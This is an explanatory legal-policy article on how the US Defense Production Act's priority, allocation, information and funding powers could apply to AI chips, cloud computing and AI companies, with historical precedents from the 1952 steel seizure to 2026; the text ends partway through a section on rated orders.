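# The Defense Production Act and other supply-priority powers as tools of AI policy, and their legal limits

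## What the Defense Production Act allows the government to do

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the US president put government orders ahead of private ones, direct where scarce goods go, pay companies to expand production, and require companies to provide information. Congress wrote it for the Korean War. Presidents have since used it for missiles, hurricane repairs and baby formula, and in 2023 President Biden relied on it to make developers of large AI models report to the Commerce Department. In 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use it to make an AI company supply the military on the Pentagon's terms. Whether the Act permits uses like these depends largely on its wording, which some official summaries misstate.

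### Origins, and the powers Congress let go

*The Defense Production Act of 1950* (Neenan and Nicastro, 2023), a Congressional Research Service history, traces the Act to the First and Second War Powers Acts of 1941 and 1942. Much of that wartime authority lapsed after 1945. When war broke out in Korea in June 1950, President Truman told Congress that the country urgently needed military supplies and that its military and economic preparedness were inseparable. Congress passed the Act that September.

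The original law had seven titles, which together gave the president broad power over the economy. Besides setting priorities for production, the president could requisition property (Title II), fix wages and prices (Title IV), force the settlement of some labor disputes (Title V) and control consumer and real estate credit (Title VI). Congress let those four titles lapse in 1953 and repealed them in 2009. Title I (priorities and allocations), Title III (finance for production) and Title VII (general provisions, including the power to obtain information) remain.

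The Act no longer lets a president seize a factory or set prices. Congress later reinforced the limit on price-setting in section 104, which bars wage or price controls under any part of the Act unless Congress first approves them by joint resolution. The Act still falls under the House Financial Services Committee and the Senate Banking Committee, whose predecessors handled the 1950 bill because it reached so far into the economy.

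### Section 101(a): priority, acceptance and allocation

Section 101(a) of *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (U.S. Congress, 1950) contains the act's strongest surviving powers. It lets the president require that work on contracts he "deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" take priority over work on any other. He may "require acceptance and performance of such contracts or orders" by any person he finds capable of performing them. He may also allocate "materials, services, and facilities" in whatever manner, on whatever conditions and to whatever extent he thinks the national defense needs.

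If a chipmaker's output is sold out for a year, priority moves the government's order to the front of the queue. Compulsory acceptance prevents the chipmaker from refusing the order. Allocation goes further, because it lets the government decide how much of the output each customer gets, even when the government is buying nothing itself.

The statute grants the acceptance power "for the purpose of assuring such priority," and much can depend on how those words are read. On a narrow reading, the government may require a company to accept and prioritize orders only for things it already sells. A broader reading relies on the word "capable," which describes what a company could do, whether or not it offers to do it. Section 707 bears on the same question. It forbids suppliers to discriminate against priority orders by charging more or by setting different terms than they would for "generally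 comparable orders." This guarantees the government terms no worse than other customers get, but does not entitle it to better ones.

Congress also excluded employment contracts from the priority power, so the government cannot use it to conscript engineers. Section 104 bars the government from using Title I to compel anyone to help produce chemical or biological weapons unless the president, or a cabinet-level official he designates, personally authorizes it. No similar clause covers any other kind of weapon or military use. Congress may have meant other military work to be compellable, or it may simply not have considered software.

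In practice, the government uses its priority power routinely and its allocation power rarely. The Defense Department puts a priority rating in virtually every eligible contract for goods under the Commerce Department's jurisdiction, according to Neenan and Nicastro, and the government can also rate contracts between two private companies, such as a prime contractor and its supplier. Civilian agencies also use ratings. The Federal Emergency Management Agency issued 515 rated orders and contracts in about three months after the 2017 hurricanes, according to *Evaluating the Defense Production Act* (Levin 2025), a CRS analyst's testimony to a House subcommittee. The allocation power descends from the controlled-materials programs of the Second World War. An official report covering 2017 found no presidential allocation action since the end of the Cold War, although the power supports the Civil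 Reserve Air Fleet, through which airlines commit aircraft for military use in a crisis.

### Section 101(b): the limit on controlling civilian markets

Section 101(b) is the main limit on Title I, but it applies only when the president uses the section's powers "to control the general distribution of any material in the civilian market." To do that, he must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense. He must also find that the government cannot meet defense needs in any other way without dislocating normal civilian distribution so badly as to cause "appreciable hardship."

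The statute requires these findings only for controlling general civilian distribution. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes them as a condition of using Title I at all, which the statute does not support. The history also supports the narrower reading. According to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense*, Congress added the subsection in 1952 and rewrote it in 1953 to keep priorities and allocations for defense production while generally ending them for the civilian market, with an exception for serious shortages.

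If the Army places a priority order for ten thousand AI chips, no official has to find that chips are scarce. If the government tells a chipmaker to serve American startups before foreign buyers, it is much closer to controlling a civilian market and would probably need the section 101(b) findings. President Trump made those findings in March 2020 for protective equipment, ventilators and other medical resources for Covid-19, and let the Secretary of Health and Human Services add further items.

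The Act is unclear about whether the government must make findings before rationing cloud capacity across the civilian market. In 1991 Congress added "services" to the things the president may allocate, but it left section 101(b), which requires the findings, as a limit on controlling "material." Someone could therefore argue that rationing cloud capacity requires no findings. However, the Act's definition of materials includes services "ancillary to the use of" a product, and renting out time on a chip looks a lot like that.

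Section 101(c) separately covers priorities and allocations meant to maximize domestic energy supplies, and it requires its own findings. Section 102 forbids hoarding materials that the president has publicly designated as scarce.

### What counts as national defense, materials and services

Every major power in the Act depends on a link to "national defense." In 1950 the term meant the operations of the armed forces, the Atomic Energy Commission and other agencies substantially concerned with defense. Section 702 now defines it to include programs for "military and energy production or construction," military or critical infrastructure assistance to foreign nations, homeland security, stockpiling, space, "and any directly related activity." The definition also covers civil emergency preparedness and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure, which includes "cyber-based" systems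 whose loss would debilitate national security, the economy or public health.

Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues in *The Defense Production Act* that presidents of both parties have used an "ever-expanding definition of national defense" to subsidize industries they favor. That description is fair, but Congress did much of the expanding itself, most recently in 2009, when it added homeland security and infrastructure assistance to foreign nations. A court asked to read the definition narrowly would have to take those amendments into account. Presidents still choose how broadly to apply the definition, and some members of Congress objected when the Biden administration used it to finance clean energy.

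"Materials" include raw materials, commodities, articles, components, products and "items of supply," along with technical information or services ancillary to their use. "Services" include "any effort that is needed for or incidental to" developing, producing, distributing or using an industrial resource or a critical technology item, as well as effort needed for other national defense programs. The president can widen the category of services on his own, because a "critical technology" includes any technology he designates as essential to the national defense.

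Chips easily fit the definition of materials, a data center is a "facility," and cloud capacity is most naturally a service. Access to an AI model is harder to classify. A company that runs a model for a customer provides a service, but a copy of the model, or a version retrained to remove a restriction, would have to qualify as a product or as technical information. The classification matters because the president can allocate only materials, services and facilities, and because it affects whether the section 101(b) findings apply.

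### Information, liability and voluntary agreements

Section 705 was the legal basis for the 2023 AI reporting requirement. It lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise," require reports and record-keeping, inspect books and premises, and take sworn testimony. The information must be necessary or appropriate "to the enforcement or the administration of this Act." The president can also use this power to study whether American industry has the "capabilities" to support the national defense.

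The Commerce Department carries out these industrial base assessments, usually through surveys. In November 2026, Newsroom America carried an announcement that Commerce and the Department of War (formerly the Defense Department) would survey about 500 manufacturing entities on the obstacles to using 3D printing in defense production. Such assessments typically examine whether industry can make what the military needs and, if not, why. A study of whether a product is dangerous to the public fits less obviously, and much of the later argument about AI reporting concerns this difference.

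Congress requires the president to issue regulations ensuring that, before an inquiry starts, a competent authority has defined its scope and purpose and no federal or other responsible agency already holds adequate data. If a company requests confidential treatment, officials may not publish the information it provides unless the president determines that withholding it would harm the national defense. Regulations under the Act must generally be open to public comment for at least 30 days, but officials can issue temporary rules without waiting if they find the circumstances urgent.

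Under Section 707, no one is liable for damages or penalties for an act "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance" with a rule or order under the Act, even if a court later holds the rule invalid. A supplier that delivers late to a private customer because a priority order came first therefore has a defense if that customer sues. But Neenan and Nicastro point out that Section 707 does not give blanket immunity against injured third parties. They also note that under *Hercules v. United States*, a 1996 Supreme Court case about the makers of Agent Orange, a contractor cannot assume that the government will cover its losses when the product hurts someone.

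Section 708 also lets the president approve "voluntary agreements" among companies that would normally risk an antitrust suit. He must first find conditions that may pose a direct threat to the national defense, and he may then consult with industry about an agreement, which no company is required to join. The Attorney General and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, or their delegates, attend the meetings where companies develop the agreement, and officials keep a verbatim transcript. Before the agreement takes effect, the Attorney General must find in writing that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. It expires after five years unless officials renew it. Companies that follow the agreement can use it as a defense to antitrust claims, though they bear the burden of proof. In an emergency, they can also use it as a defense to some claims for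 breach of contract.

### Title III: paying for capacity

Title III lets the president support industry financially by making or guaranteeing loans, buying goods or committing to buy them, paying subsidies, and installing equipment in private plants. For purchases and similar support under section 303, he must normally determine in writing that the item is essential to the national defense, that industry cannot reasonably be expected to supply it in time without help, and that the chosen measure is the most cost-effective. Congress must authorize by law any support under that section that would bring the total for a single shortfall above $50 million. The president can waive these requirements during a national emergency, or when he personally determines that a shortfall would severely impair national defense capability.

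Funding under the Act has grown quickly. Congress appropriated about $952 million to the Defense Production Act Fund for fiscal years 2010 through 2019, and at least $4.4 billion for 2020 through 2025, by Levin's count. The Defense Department requested about $30.4 billion for fiscal 2027. In October 2026, CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026) reported that the administration would use the Act's funding to raise gasoline and diesel output, a plan experts viewed with skepticism. Title III matters to AI policy mainly as a possible source of money for chip plants and power supply. Companies can refuse the money and the conditions that come with it.

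### Who exercises the powers, and what happens to a company that refuses

The Act gives nearly all of its powers to the president, who has delegated most of them to cabinet departments. Executive Order 13603, which President Obama issued in March 2012, governs the delegation and divides the Title I powers by type of resource. Agriculture is responsible for food and farm supplies, Energy for energy, Health and Human Services for health resources, Transportation for civil transportation, and Defense for water. Commerce is responsible for all other materials, services and facilities, including chips, servers and cloud computing.

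Under Executive Order 13603, departments may use their Title I authority only to support programs that one of three officials has determined in writing to be necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense. The Secretary of Defense decides for military programs, the Secretary of Energy for energy programs and the Secretary of Homeland Security for the rest. Commerce therefore needs another department's determination before it can use a rating to support an AI program. The Defense Department has a determination for its own programs and places ratings using authority delegated by Commerce. Because the president imposed this requirement by executive order, he can also set it aside. The March 2020 order on medical supplies began its delegation with the words "Notwithstanding Executive Order 13603."

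Anyone who willfully violates Title I, or willfully refuses a lawful demand under section 705, can be fined up to $10,000, imprisoned for up to a year, or both. The fine would matter little to a large technology company, though the prospect of prison might worry its executives. Section 706 gives the government a stronger tool. It can ask a federal court to order compliance once it can show that someone has violated the Act or is about to, and a company that defied the order would be in contempt of court. The company can use the same proceeding to argue that the government's demand exceeds the statute.

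### The sunset and the 2025 lapse

Most of the Act expires on a fixed date unless Congress renews it. This has been true from the start, and Congress has renewed the expiring provisions at least 53 times, sometimes for a few months and sometimes for five or six years. Each renewal gives Congress a chance to amend the powers or criticize how a president has used them. The powers can also lapse if a dispute over something else blocks renewal.

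That happened on September 30, 2025, when the deadline passed during a budget standoff that shut down much of the government. Agencies lost the authority to put priority ratings on new contracts and to make new Title III awards, though work generally continued on awards they had already made and funded, according to a report at the time in Inside Government Contracts, a blog of the law firm Covington. Another law firm, Haynes Boone, judged in *Defense Production Act Lapse* that the loss of the rating power probably had the widest effect on contractors. The lapse also delayed the government's announced plan to take a 10 percent stake in the mining company Trilogy Metals, which disclosed that the investment would not close until Congress reauthorized the Act.

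The lapse ended in November 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) records one extension to January 30, 2026, and another to September 30, 2026. The renewal bills that followed would change some of the powers as well as extend them. The Act had lapsed before, most notably from October 1990 to August 1991, and Congress closed that gap by backdating the renewal.

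Sections 104, 707 and 708 of the Act are permanent, as is section 721, the basis for government review of foreign takeovers. A 1975 law keeps the energy power in section 101(c) in effect even if the rest of the Act expires. It is less clear when the power to demand information under section 705 ends. Section 717, the sunset clause, does not exempt section 705, but section 705 by its own terms lasts for two years after the Act ceases to be in effect. On the more natural reading, a president could keep demanding information well after losing the power to place priority orders.

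### Four things a government might want from an AI company

Disputes over using the Act for AI differ according to what the government is trying to do. If the Pentagon orders computing capacity and requires the supplier to serve it before other customers, it is using the Act as Congress intended in 1950, and the dispute will mostly be about what the supplier can be made to sell and on what terms. If the government directs supply, for instance by reserving a share of a chipmaker's output for domestic laboratories, that is allocation, and section 101(b) applies once the direction amounts to general control of a civilian market.

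The Act also lets the government demand information. A company required to report the size of its computing clusters does not have to sell anything or change its plans. The legal question is whether the report helps administer the Act or supports a real study of the industrial base.

The Act is weakest as a tool for regulating conduct. No section plainly authorizes an official to order a company not to release a model until it passes a safety test, for example. Section 704 lets the president issue regulations and orders "to carry out this Act," so any rule must rest on another power in the statute, and the titles that regulated prices, wages and credit ended in 1953. A defender of such an order would probably start with the allocation clause, which lets the president attach conditions without specifying what kind. Section 705 could encourage testing indirectly, since a company that must report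 the results of its safety tests may run tests it would otherwise have skipped.

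## Earlier uses that tested the limits: steel, natural gas, ventilators, meat and baby formula

Lawyers who argue about the reach of the Defense Production Act repeatedly cite a handful of episodes between 1952 and 2022, few of which reached a court. In the most famous, the steel seizure of 1952, President Truman had the Act available but chose not to use it.

### The steel seizure of 1952

Late in 1951 the large steel companies and the United Steelworkers failed to agree on a new contract. Federal mediators could not settle the dispute, so President Truman referred it to the Wage Stabilization Board, which also failed to settle it. The union called a nationwide strike for just after midnight on April 9, 1952. American troops were fighting in Korea, and almost all of their weapons contained steel. A few hours before the deadline, Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take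 possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Sawyer told the company presidents to stay on as managers for the United States and follow his regulations. The companies obeyed under protest and sued.

At that time, section 201(b) of the Act let the government condemn private facilities for defense use, under a requisition title that lapsed a year later. Government lawyers conceded that Truman had not met the section's conditions, and they called its procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. Priority orders under Title I would not have helped much either. They bind suppliers, but the steel companies were not refusing military orders. Their workers were about to strike, and Title I does not cover employment contracts. Truman relied instead on his constitutional powers as chief executive and commander in chief.

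Six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). Justice Hugo Black, writing for the Court, reasoned that the president's power to issue the order had to come from a statute or the Constitution. No statute authorized the seizure, and in 1947 Congress had rejected an amendment that would have allowed seizures to prevent strikes. Black also held that the president's powers as commander in chief did not justify the order, because taking private property to keep labor disputes from stopping production was a job for lawmakers, not military authorities.

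A district judge granted the companies a preliminary injunction on April 30, and the Supreme Court ruled for them on June 2, less than eight weeks after the seizure. The government had argued that the companies should accept the seizure and claim compensation afterwards. The Court doubted that they could recover money for an unlawful taking and expected the damage to an operating business to be hard to measure. A company facing an unusual order under the Act today would probably give the same reasons for seeking an early injunction.

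Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result but wrote separately, and later lawyers have relied on his opinion more than on Black's. He described three situations:

- Congress has authorized what the president does, expressly or by implication. The president's authority is then at its maximum, and anyone attacking the action carries a heavy burden.
- Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. The president can rely only on his own powers, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight," where the result is likely to depend on events more than on legal theory.
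- The president acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress. His power is then "at its lowest ebb," and a court can uphold him only by finding that the Constitution puts the subject beyond Congress's control.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the last group because Congress had already legislated on when the government could take over a plant. Truman had used none of the three relevant laws: the Selective Service Act of 1948, which covered plants that refused compulsory government orders; the Defense Production Act, which covered condemnation; and the Taft-Hartley Act, which covered strikes that threatened the wider economy.

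*Youngstown* therefore does not settle how far the Act reaches, but it shows why that matters. If the Act covers an order, the president has Congress behind him and courts will give him wide latitude. Otherwise he needs another source of power, and Congress has withdrawn some of those, including the Act's own requisition title. But the seizure provision in the Selective Service Act, which Jackson cited, is still law. Although that statute's priority power is narrower than the one in Title I, as Neenan and Nicastro point out, a company that refused a compulsory order for military supplies might still face seizure under it.

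### Informal pressure: the Eastern Air Lines case

During the Vietnam War the Pentagon got priority for many of its aircraft by asking manufacturers for it. Under the Commerce Department's system, suppliers must fill orders rated DO before unrated orders, and orders rated DX before either. Since the Korean War the government had given airliners the same DO rating as military planes. At the end of 1965, as war orders surged, the Defense Department tried to take away the airliners' rating. Manufacturers and airlines objected because they would have lost their claim on scarce metal and parts. The department dropped the request, and in return the manufacturers agreed to fill military orders first even when both carried the same rating. Farris Bryant, the director of the Office of Emergency Planning, approved the arrangement in a letter of July 1966. Officials told individual firms that a formal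 directive would follow if they resisted.

Eastern Air Lines had contracts with Douglas Aircraft, which became McDonnell Douglas in 1967, for nearly 100 jets. Ninety arrived an average of 80 days late, and Eastern sued. Douglas argued that its suppliers, including the sole maker of its engines, had put military work first. The head of one landing-gear company testified that serving Douglas first would have been profitable, but that he did not think he was free to do so. The trial judge told the jury that only formal written orders under the Act could excuse a delay. The jury excused none of the delays, and Eastern won about $24.5 million.

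Ainsworth (1976), writing for the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the verdict in *Eastern Air Lines, Inc. v. McDonnell Douglas Corporation* and ordered a new trial. He reasoned that the Act does not require the government to use a particular form when it asks for priority. Courts had excused suppliers who gave way to informal demands in both world wars, and one had said that an order might take the form of a "polite request." In 1950 the Secretary of Commerce had told Congress that the government would try voluntary methods first and keep its compulsory powers as a "big stick." Resistance would also have been futile, because the officials making the requests could cancel the airliners' rating or issue a directive at any time.

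Both the Act and the contract therefore protected McDonnell Douglas from liability for delays the government had caused. Ainsworth read "order" in section 707, the Act's liability shield, to include informal requests of this kind. The contract excused delays caused by "any act of government" or by "governmental priorities." Because the contract named those events, McDonnell Douglas did not have to show that they were unforeseeable. A new jury still had to decide how many of the late days the government had caused. Eastern blamed bad management at Douglas, although it had told its shareholders for years that the war was responsible.

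This case is a strong precedent for a supplier that yields to government pressure. If a cloud company moved military work to the front of its queue after a call from the Pentagon, and a private customer sued over the delay, the company would cite it. The case is much less useful to the government. No supplier in it had refused, so the judges did not have to decide what officials could have done to one that did. The officials had also asked for something that Title I plainly covers, priority delivery of goods the military was already buying. A court might well be less forgiving if officials had used the threat of the Act to get a concession that the Act could not compel.

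### The California gas orders of 2001

In January 2001 the federal government used the Act to make private companies sell natural gas to a private utility that they thought might not pay. This precedent has the fullest public record of how government lawyers justified stretching Title I.

Pacific Gas & Electric (PG&E), which served northern and central California, risked running short of gas because it was losing money on electricity. The state's investor-owned utilities could charge consumers only about 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, while peak wholesale prices had reached 30 cents. PG&E could pass on the full cost of the gas it bought, but the same company ran both businesses, and its credit rating collapsed. Gas suppliers began to demand prepayment or guarantees that it could not provide. By January 12 its managers feared losing as much as 40 percent of their gas. Under state rules, PG&E would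 then probably have had to take gas that was passing through its pipes to independent power stations. It expected the owners of that gas to redirect their supplies within about two days, which would also have cut electricity generation.

PG&E and Governor Gray Davis appealed to President Clinton. On January 19, his last full day in office, Clinton authorized the Energy Secretary to use the Act to compel continued supplies, as the Senate Banking Committee's *Gramm Comments on California Energy Crisis* (2001) recorded. The incoming Bush administration briefly extended the orders, and the intervention lasted about two weeks. Suppliers had to keep selling to PG&E on its usual terms, with payment due on the 25th of the following month and no prepayment.

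Senator Phil Gramm, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, held a hearing on February 9. In the committee's transcript, *The California Energy Crisis and Use of the Defense Production Act* (2002), he calls the Act "the most powerful and potentially dangerous American law." Eric Fygi, the Energy Department's acting general counsel, defended the orders. He said his lawyers had first looked at the Natural Gas Policy Act, whose emergency provisions were useful but could not force a company to sell to a particular buyer. The Defense Production Act supplied that power, and the department relied on section 101(a) and the energy provision, section 101(c).

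Gramm pressed Fygi hardest on the connection to national defense. The department had a list of military and NASA sites in PG&E's territory, but it had not studied whether the gas it was compelling companies to supply would reach them. Fygi replied that the department would have needed such a study only to allocate gas, and it had merely given priority to orders. He added that a finding about the defense connection is a prediction, which courts treat with great deference, and he cited a Supreme Court decision accepting a president's judgment that oil imports threatened national security. The difficulty with this position, as Gramm had already pointed out, is that almost anything that affects a region will affect some defense activity there.

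Gramm and Fygi also disagreed about what counts as a shortage. PG&E's chief executive had written to the governor that "this is a credit-based shortage, not a physical supply shortage." Gramm argued that if a credit-based shortage was enough, a president could order companies to supply any large buyer that had run out of credit. Fygi thought a shortage caused by a credit crunch was legally no different from one caused by a strike or a broken pipeline. He also called the situation unique, because no utility had previously been forbidden to charge what its power cost.

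Gramm's point is stronger under section 101(c) than under section 101(a). Section 101(c) requires a finding that the supplies are scarce, and it is hard to call gas scarce when the buyer admits there is plenty. Section 101(a) requires no such finding for a priority order, so the orders could have stood on that section alone if the link to defense was strong enough. Gramm's weaker argument was that section 101(c) was about equipment, because a 1975 Senate report on it mentioned pipe, pumps, drilling rigs and roof bolts. Fygi answered that "materials" should mean the same thing in both sections, and that the 1950 drafters expressly had petroleum in mind.

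Fygi would not say who would pay if PG&E defaulted. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to compensate owners when it takes their property, but he said that whether a forced sale on credit amounts to a taking would depend on the facts. PG&E had paid its December gas bills on time, and the first payment for gas delivered under the orders was not yet due. It filed for bankruptcy two months later. Any order compelling a sale to a private buyer rather than to the government raises this problem, because the seller has to bear a credit risk it had declined.

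Clinton had also set aside the procedure for using the Act that he had established by executive order in 1994. Fygi accepted that the usual steps between departments help prevent abuse. He gave the example of an imaginary toolmaker that tells an Air Force contractor to wait a year. The Defense and Commerce departments would normally both consider the case before anyone moved the contractor up the queue. He also cited a Justice Department review of petroleum emergency powers (1982), which had concluded that the Act is not really an emergency measure, although presidents can use it in emergencies. He said there had been no time for the usual process in California.

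The orders ended before any court had ruled on them. Gramm told the hearing that he did not intend to see the Act extended again without substantial revision. When Congress amended the Act in 2003, it made it broader. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending, Congress had added emergency preparedness to the definition of national defense in 1994, and in 2003 it added the protection and restoration of infrastructure. A lawyer defending the same order today could therefore point to the gas network itself, whereas Fygi had to look for military bases and a NASA site on the map.

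### Ventilators from a carmaker

During the Covid-19 pandemic, civilian agencies used Title I far more than they had before. Neenan and Nicastro cite a Government Accountability Office count of at least 73 uses for the pandemic response between March 2020 and September 2021. Most of them gave orders from the government or its suppliers priority over other orders for products the seller already made.

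The order to General Motors was different because GM did not make ventilators. On March 27, 2020, President Trump directed the Secretary of Health and Human Services to use the Act to make GM accept, perform and prioritize ventilator contracts, in whatever number the secretary thought appropriate. Levin reports that the department signed a $489.4 million contract in April for 30,000 ventilators, or roughly $16,300 each.

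On paper, the GM ventilator order is the best support for the broad reading of "capable" in section 101(a). GM had factories, engineers and suppliers, and Trump treated those as enough. If the government can order a carmaker to build medical devices, it could presumably order an AI company to build a version of its model that the company does not sell.

The facts make the GM order a weaker precedent than that. Before Trump signed it, GM had already teamed up with Ventec, a small ventilator manufacturer, and was preparing to build Ventec's design at a plant in Indiana. GM negotiated a price and did not contest the order, so no judge had to consider whether Trump was right to read "capable" as covering a product outside a company's business, or what would have happened if GM had said it could not do the work.

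The government also revived the allocation power. In April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency barred companies from exporting certain respirators, surgical masks and medical gloves without its approval, to keep them for use in the United States. This let the agency decide which country's customers would get the goods, even if it did not buy them itself.

### Keeping meat plants open

The meat order of April 2020 came closest to using the Act against other regulators. Covid-19 was spreading fast among workers who stood close together on processing lines, and some plants had closed, several under pressure from state or local health officials. On April 28 Trump issued Executive Order 13917, which found that meat and poultry met the conditions of section 101(b), the provision on controlling civilian markets, and delegated his Title I powers over them to the Secretary of Agriculture.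 It told the secretary to take all appropriate action to keep processors operating, consistent with guidance from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA).

That guidance recommended measures such as spacing workers apart and screening them for symptoms, but plants did not have to follow it. By linking it to the Act, Trump raised the possibility that it would become the only standard that applied. The same day, senior Labor Department officials declared that, because the president had invoked the Act, state and local authorities could not rely on the guidance to close a plant or make it follow different procedures. If that position had held up, a supply statute would have limited local health departments' power to protect workers.

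The Agriculture Department never tested it by ordering a particular plant to operate. Instead, Secretary Sonny Perdue wrote to governors and companies urging them to keep plants open and warned that he might take further action under the Act. Many newspapers nevertheless reported that Trump had ordered the plants to stay open, and Tyson Foods, one of the largest processors, later made a similar argument in court.

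Workers and the families of workers who had died sued Tyson in state courts, claiming it had failed to protect employees. Tyson tried to move the cases to federal court under a statute that covers people "acting under" a federal officer. It argued that it had kept its plants running at the federal government's direction, citing the Act and earlier statements that food companies were critical infrastructure. The Eighth Circuit rejected this argument in *Buljic v. Tyson Foods* (2021), about a pork plant in Waterloo, Iowa, and the Fifth Circuit did the same in *Glenn v. Tyson Foods* (2022), about plants in Texas.

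Both courts sent the lawsuits back to state court. In their view, Tyson was running its own business with the government's encouragement, but without a federal order to do so. The executive order did not change this, because Trump had addressed it to the Secretary of Agriculture, not to Tyson, and had issued it after much of the conduct that the workers complained about.

The Fifth Circuit also decided the 1976 *Eastern Air Lines* case, which held that informal government pressure could excuse a supplier's late deliveries. That pressure came with a specific threat to issue a directive. The two rulings are compatible because they answer different questions. In 2022 Tyson wanted to move its case out of state court on the grounds that it had been helping the federal government, which requires a closer relationship with the government than excusing late deliveries does. A company under pressure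 from Washington could therefore have a defense against its customers and still have to defend its treatment of workers in state court.

The Tyson rulings concerned only which court should hear the cases. Neither circuit decided whether Perdue could have compelled a plant to stay open, whether his order would have overridden a health department's, or whether section 707 would have protected a company that infected its workers while obeying. Those questions matter for AI because a federal official might want to use the Act to keep running a service that a state regulator had restricted. The Tyson cases suggest that a company would need an order addressed to it before it could claim it had no choice.

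### Ingredients for baby formula

In February 2022 Abbott, one of the largest American makers of infant formula, recalled several products and stopped production at its plant in Sturgis, Michigan, after inspectors found dangerous bacteria there. Shelves emptied within months. On May 18 President Biden delegated Title I authority to the Secretary of Health and Human Services so that formula makers could get ingredients ahead of other customers. Levin lists this among recent uses of Title I outside defense.

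The first orders, a few days later, gave Abbott priority for raw materials such as sugar and corn syrup and gave Reckitt, another manufacturer, priority for filters and other single-use supplies. The companies that sold those goods had to serve formula makers before their other customers. Nobody had to change what they made, and I know of no supplier that challenged the orders in court.

The Biden administration used the Act to relieve the baby formula shortage, while the Food and Drug Administration remained responsible for deciding whether the formula was safe to sell. Abbott could reopen its Sturgis plant only under a court-approved agreement with the agency, which drew its authority from food law. An AI policy built the same way would use the Act to get chips to a laboratory, but would need a different statute as the basis for deciding whether the laboratory's model was safe to release.

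### Munitions and energy in 2026

Journalists often write that a president has "invoked" the Act without saying which part, though its parts grant very different powers. On June 11, 2026, Trump found that limited production capacity and fragile supply chains might pose a direct threat to the national defense. A Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*, listed solid rocket motors, igniters and guidance systems among the tightest bottlenecks. But Trump's memorandum gave Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth authority to pursue voluntary agreements with industry, which fall under Title VII. It provided no money and did not order any company to produce anything.

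In October, Trump formally determined that shortfalls in energy production put the national defense at risk, according to *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production* (Jeyaretnam, 2026). The administration plans to draw on the Act's funding, which suggests it is using Title III. Oil companies can turn down a subsidy, whereas the gas suppliers of 2001 had to supply PG&E.

### Why so few of these orders reached a judge

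Presidents have used Title I for bombers, hurricane repairs, a utility's gas supply and corn syrup, and courts have rarely had to decide whether they exceeded their authority. The suppliers usually had little reason to sue. GM wanted to build ventilators, the California orders expired within weeks, and section 707 protected suppliers that complied. The lack of challenges is therefore poor evidence that judges would uphold a more ambitious order. A company that objected on principle and expected the order to last would have much more reason to challenge it.

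There is even less precedent for using the Act to set standards of conduct. In most of these cases, officials decided who would get a product and when, and left the supplier or another regulator to decide how to make it safely. The meat order was the main exception, and even there the Agriculture Department went no further than letters and warnings. An official who wanted to use Title I to impose safety rules on AI developers would therefore have to argue mainly from the words of the statute.

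## A priority-rated order for AI chips or cloud computing, step by step

The Commerce Department carries out the president's Title I powers through the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, a set of regulations at 15 CFR part 700. Makers of aircraft parts and radar sets routinely work under it. It also covers AI chips and cloud computing, which fall under Commerce's jurisdiction, so an official who urgently needed computing capacity could use the existing rules. The harder problems would be determining a company's normal terms and getting more chips from factories outside the United States.

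### Who can place a rated order

A rated order has to support an approved national defense program. Commerce lets five agencies place ratings themselves: the Departments of Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services, and the General Services Administration, which buys supplies for much of the government. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce office that runs the system, lists no approved program specifically for AI or cloud computing in its *Clarifications and Updates to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulation* (2024). The closest categories include "Electronic and communications equipment" (symbol A7) and "Critical infrastructure protection and restoration" (symbol N7).

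The Pentagon could easily use either A7 or its miscellaneous category for chips that analyze drone video. An agency that wanted computing power to test commercial AI models for safety would have a harder time, because it would probably have to persuade the Department of Homeland Security that the testing protected critical infrastructure.

Private companies place rated orders too. Under the regulations, which CustomsMobile reproduces, a contractor that receives a rated order must use the same rating to buy the parts and services it needs to fill it. An AI developer with a rated Pentagon contract would have to rate the cloud time it bought for that work. It could not use the rating to get more capacity than the contract required, or sooner than necessary. If it bought capacity for its commercial products in the same purchase, it would have to list the rated part separately, and the cloud company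 would have to prioritize only that part.

Commerce's system does not cover electricity. The White House's *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act* (2026), an executive order of September 8, lets the Secretaries of the Interior and Energy each use the Title I powers independently for the forms of energy they oversee. If a data center had idle chips because it lacked power, an agency could use Commerce's system to rate an order for a transformer, but only Interior or Energy could direct the electricity itself. Commerce's system also excludes certain communications services that fall under a separate 2012 executive order, so a cloud company might contest an order that included network capacity.

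All of this depends on Title I being in force, although Haynes Boone thought agencies could arguably still place rated orders during the 2025 lapse under umbrella contracts that already carried a rating. This could matter for computing because the Pentagon buys much of its commercial cloud capacity through an umbrella contract with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Congress's December 2025 extension ran to September 30, 2026. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) describes the administration's October plan to provide up to $150 million for oil refining under Title III. The plan suggests that the Act was still in use, but it is only indirect evidence about the power to rate orders.

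### What the order must contain, and how fast the company must answer

A rated order needs four things:

- a priority rating and program symbol, such as DO-A7;
- a specific delivery date;
- the signature of someone authorized to place rated orders;
- a statement that the order is certified for national defense use and that the supplier must follow the regulations.

Federal contracts normally include the last of these as a standard clause, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *52.211-15 Defense Priority and Allocation Requirements*.

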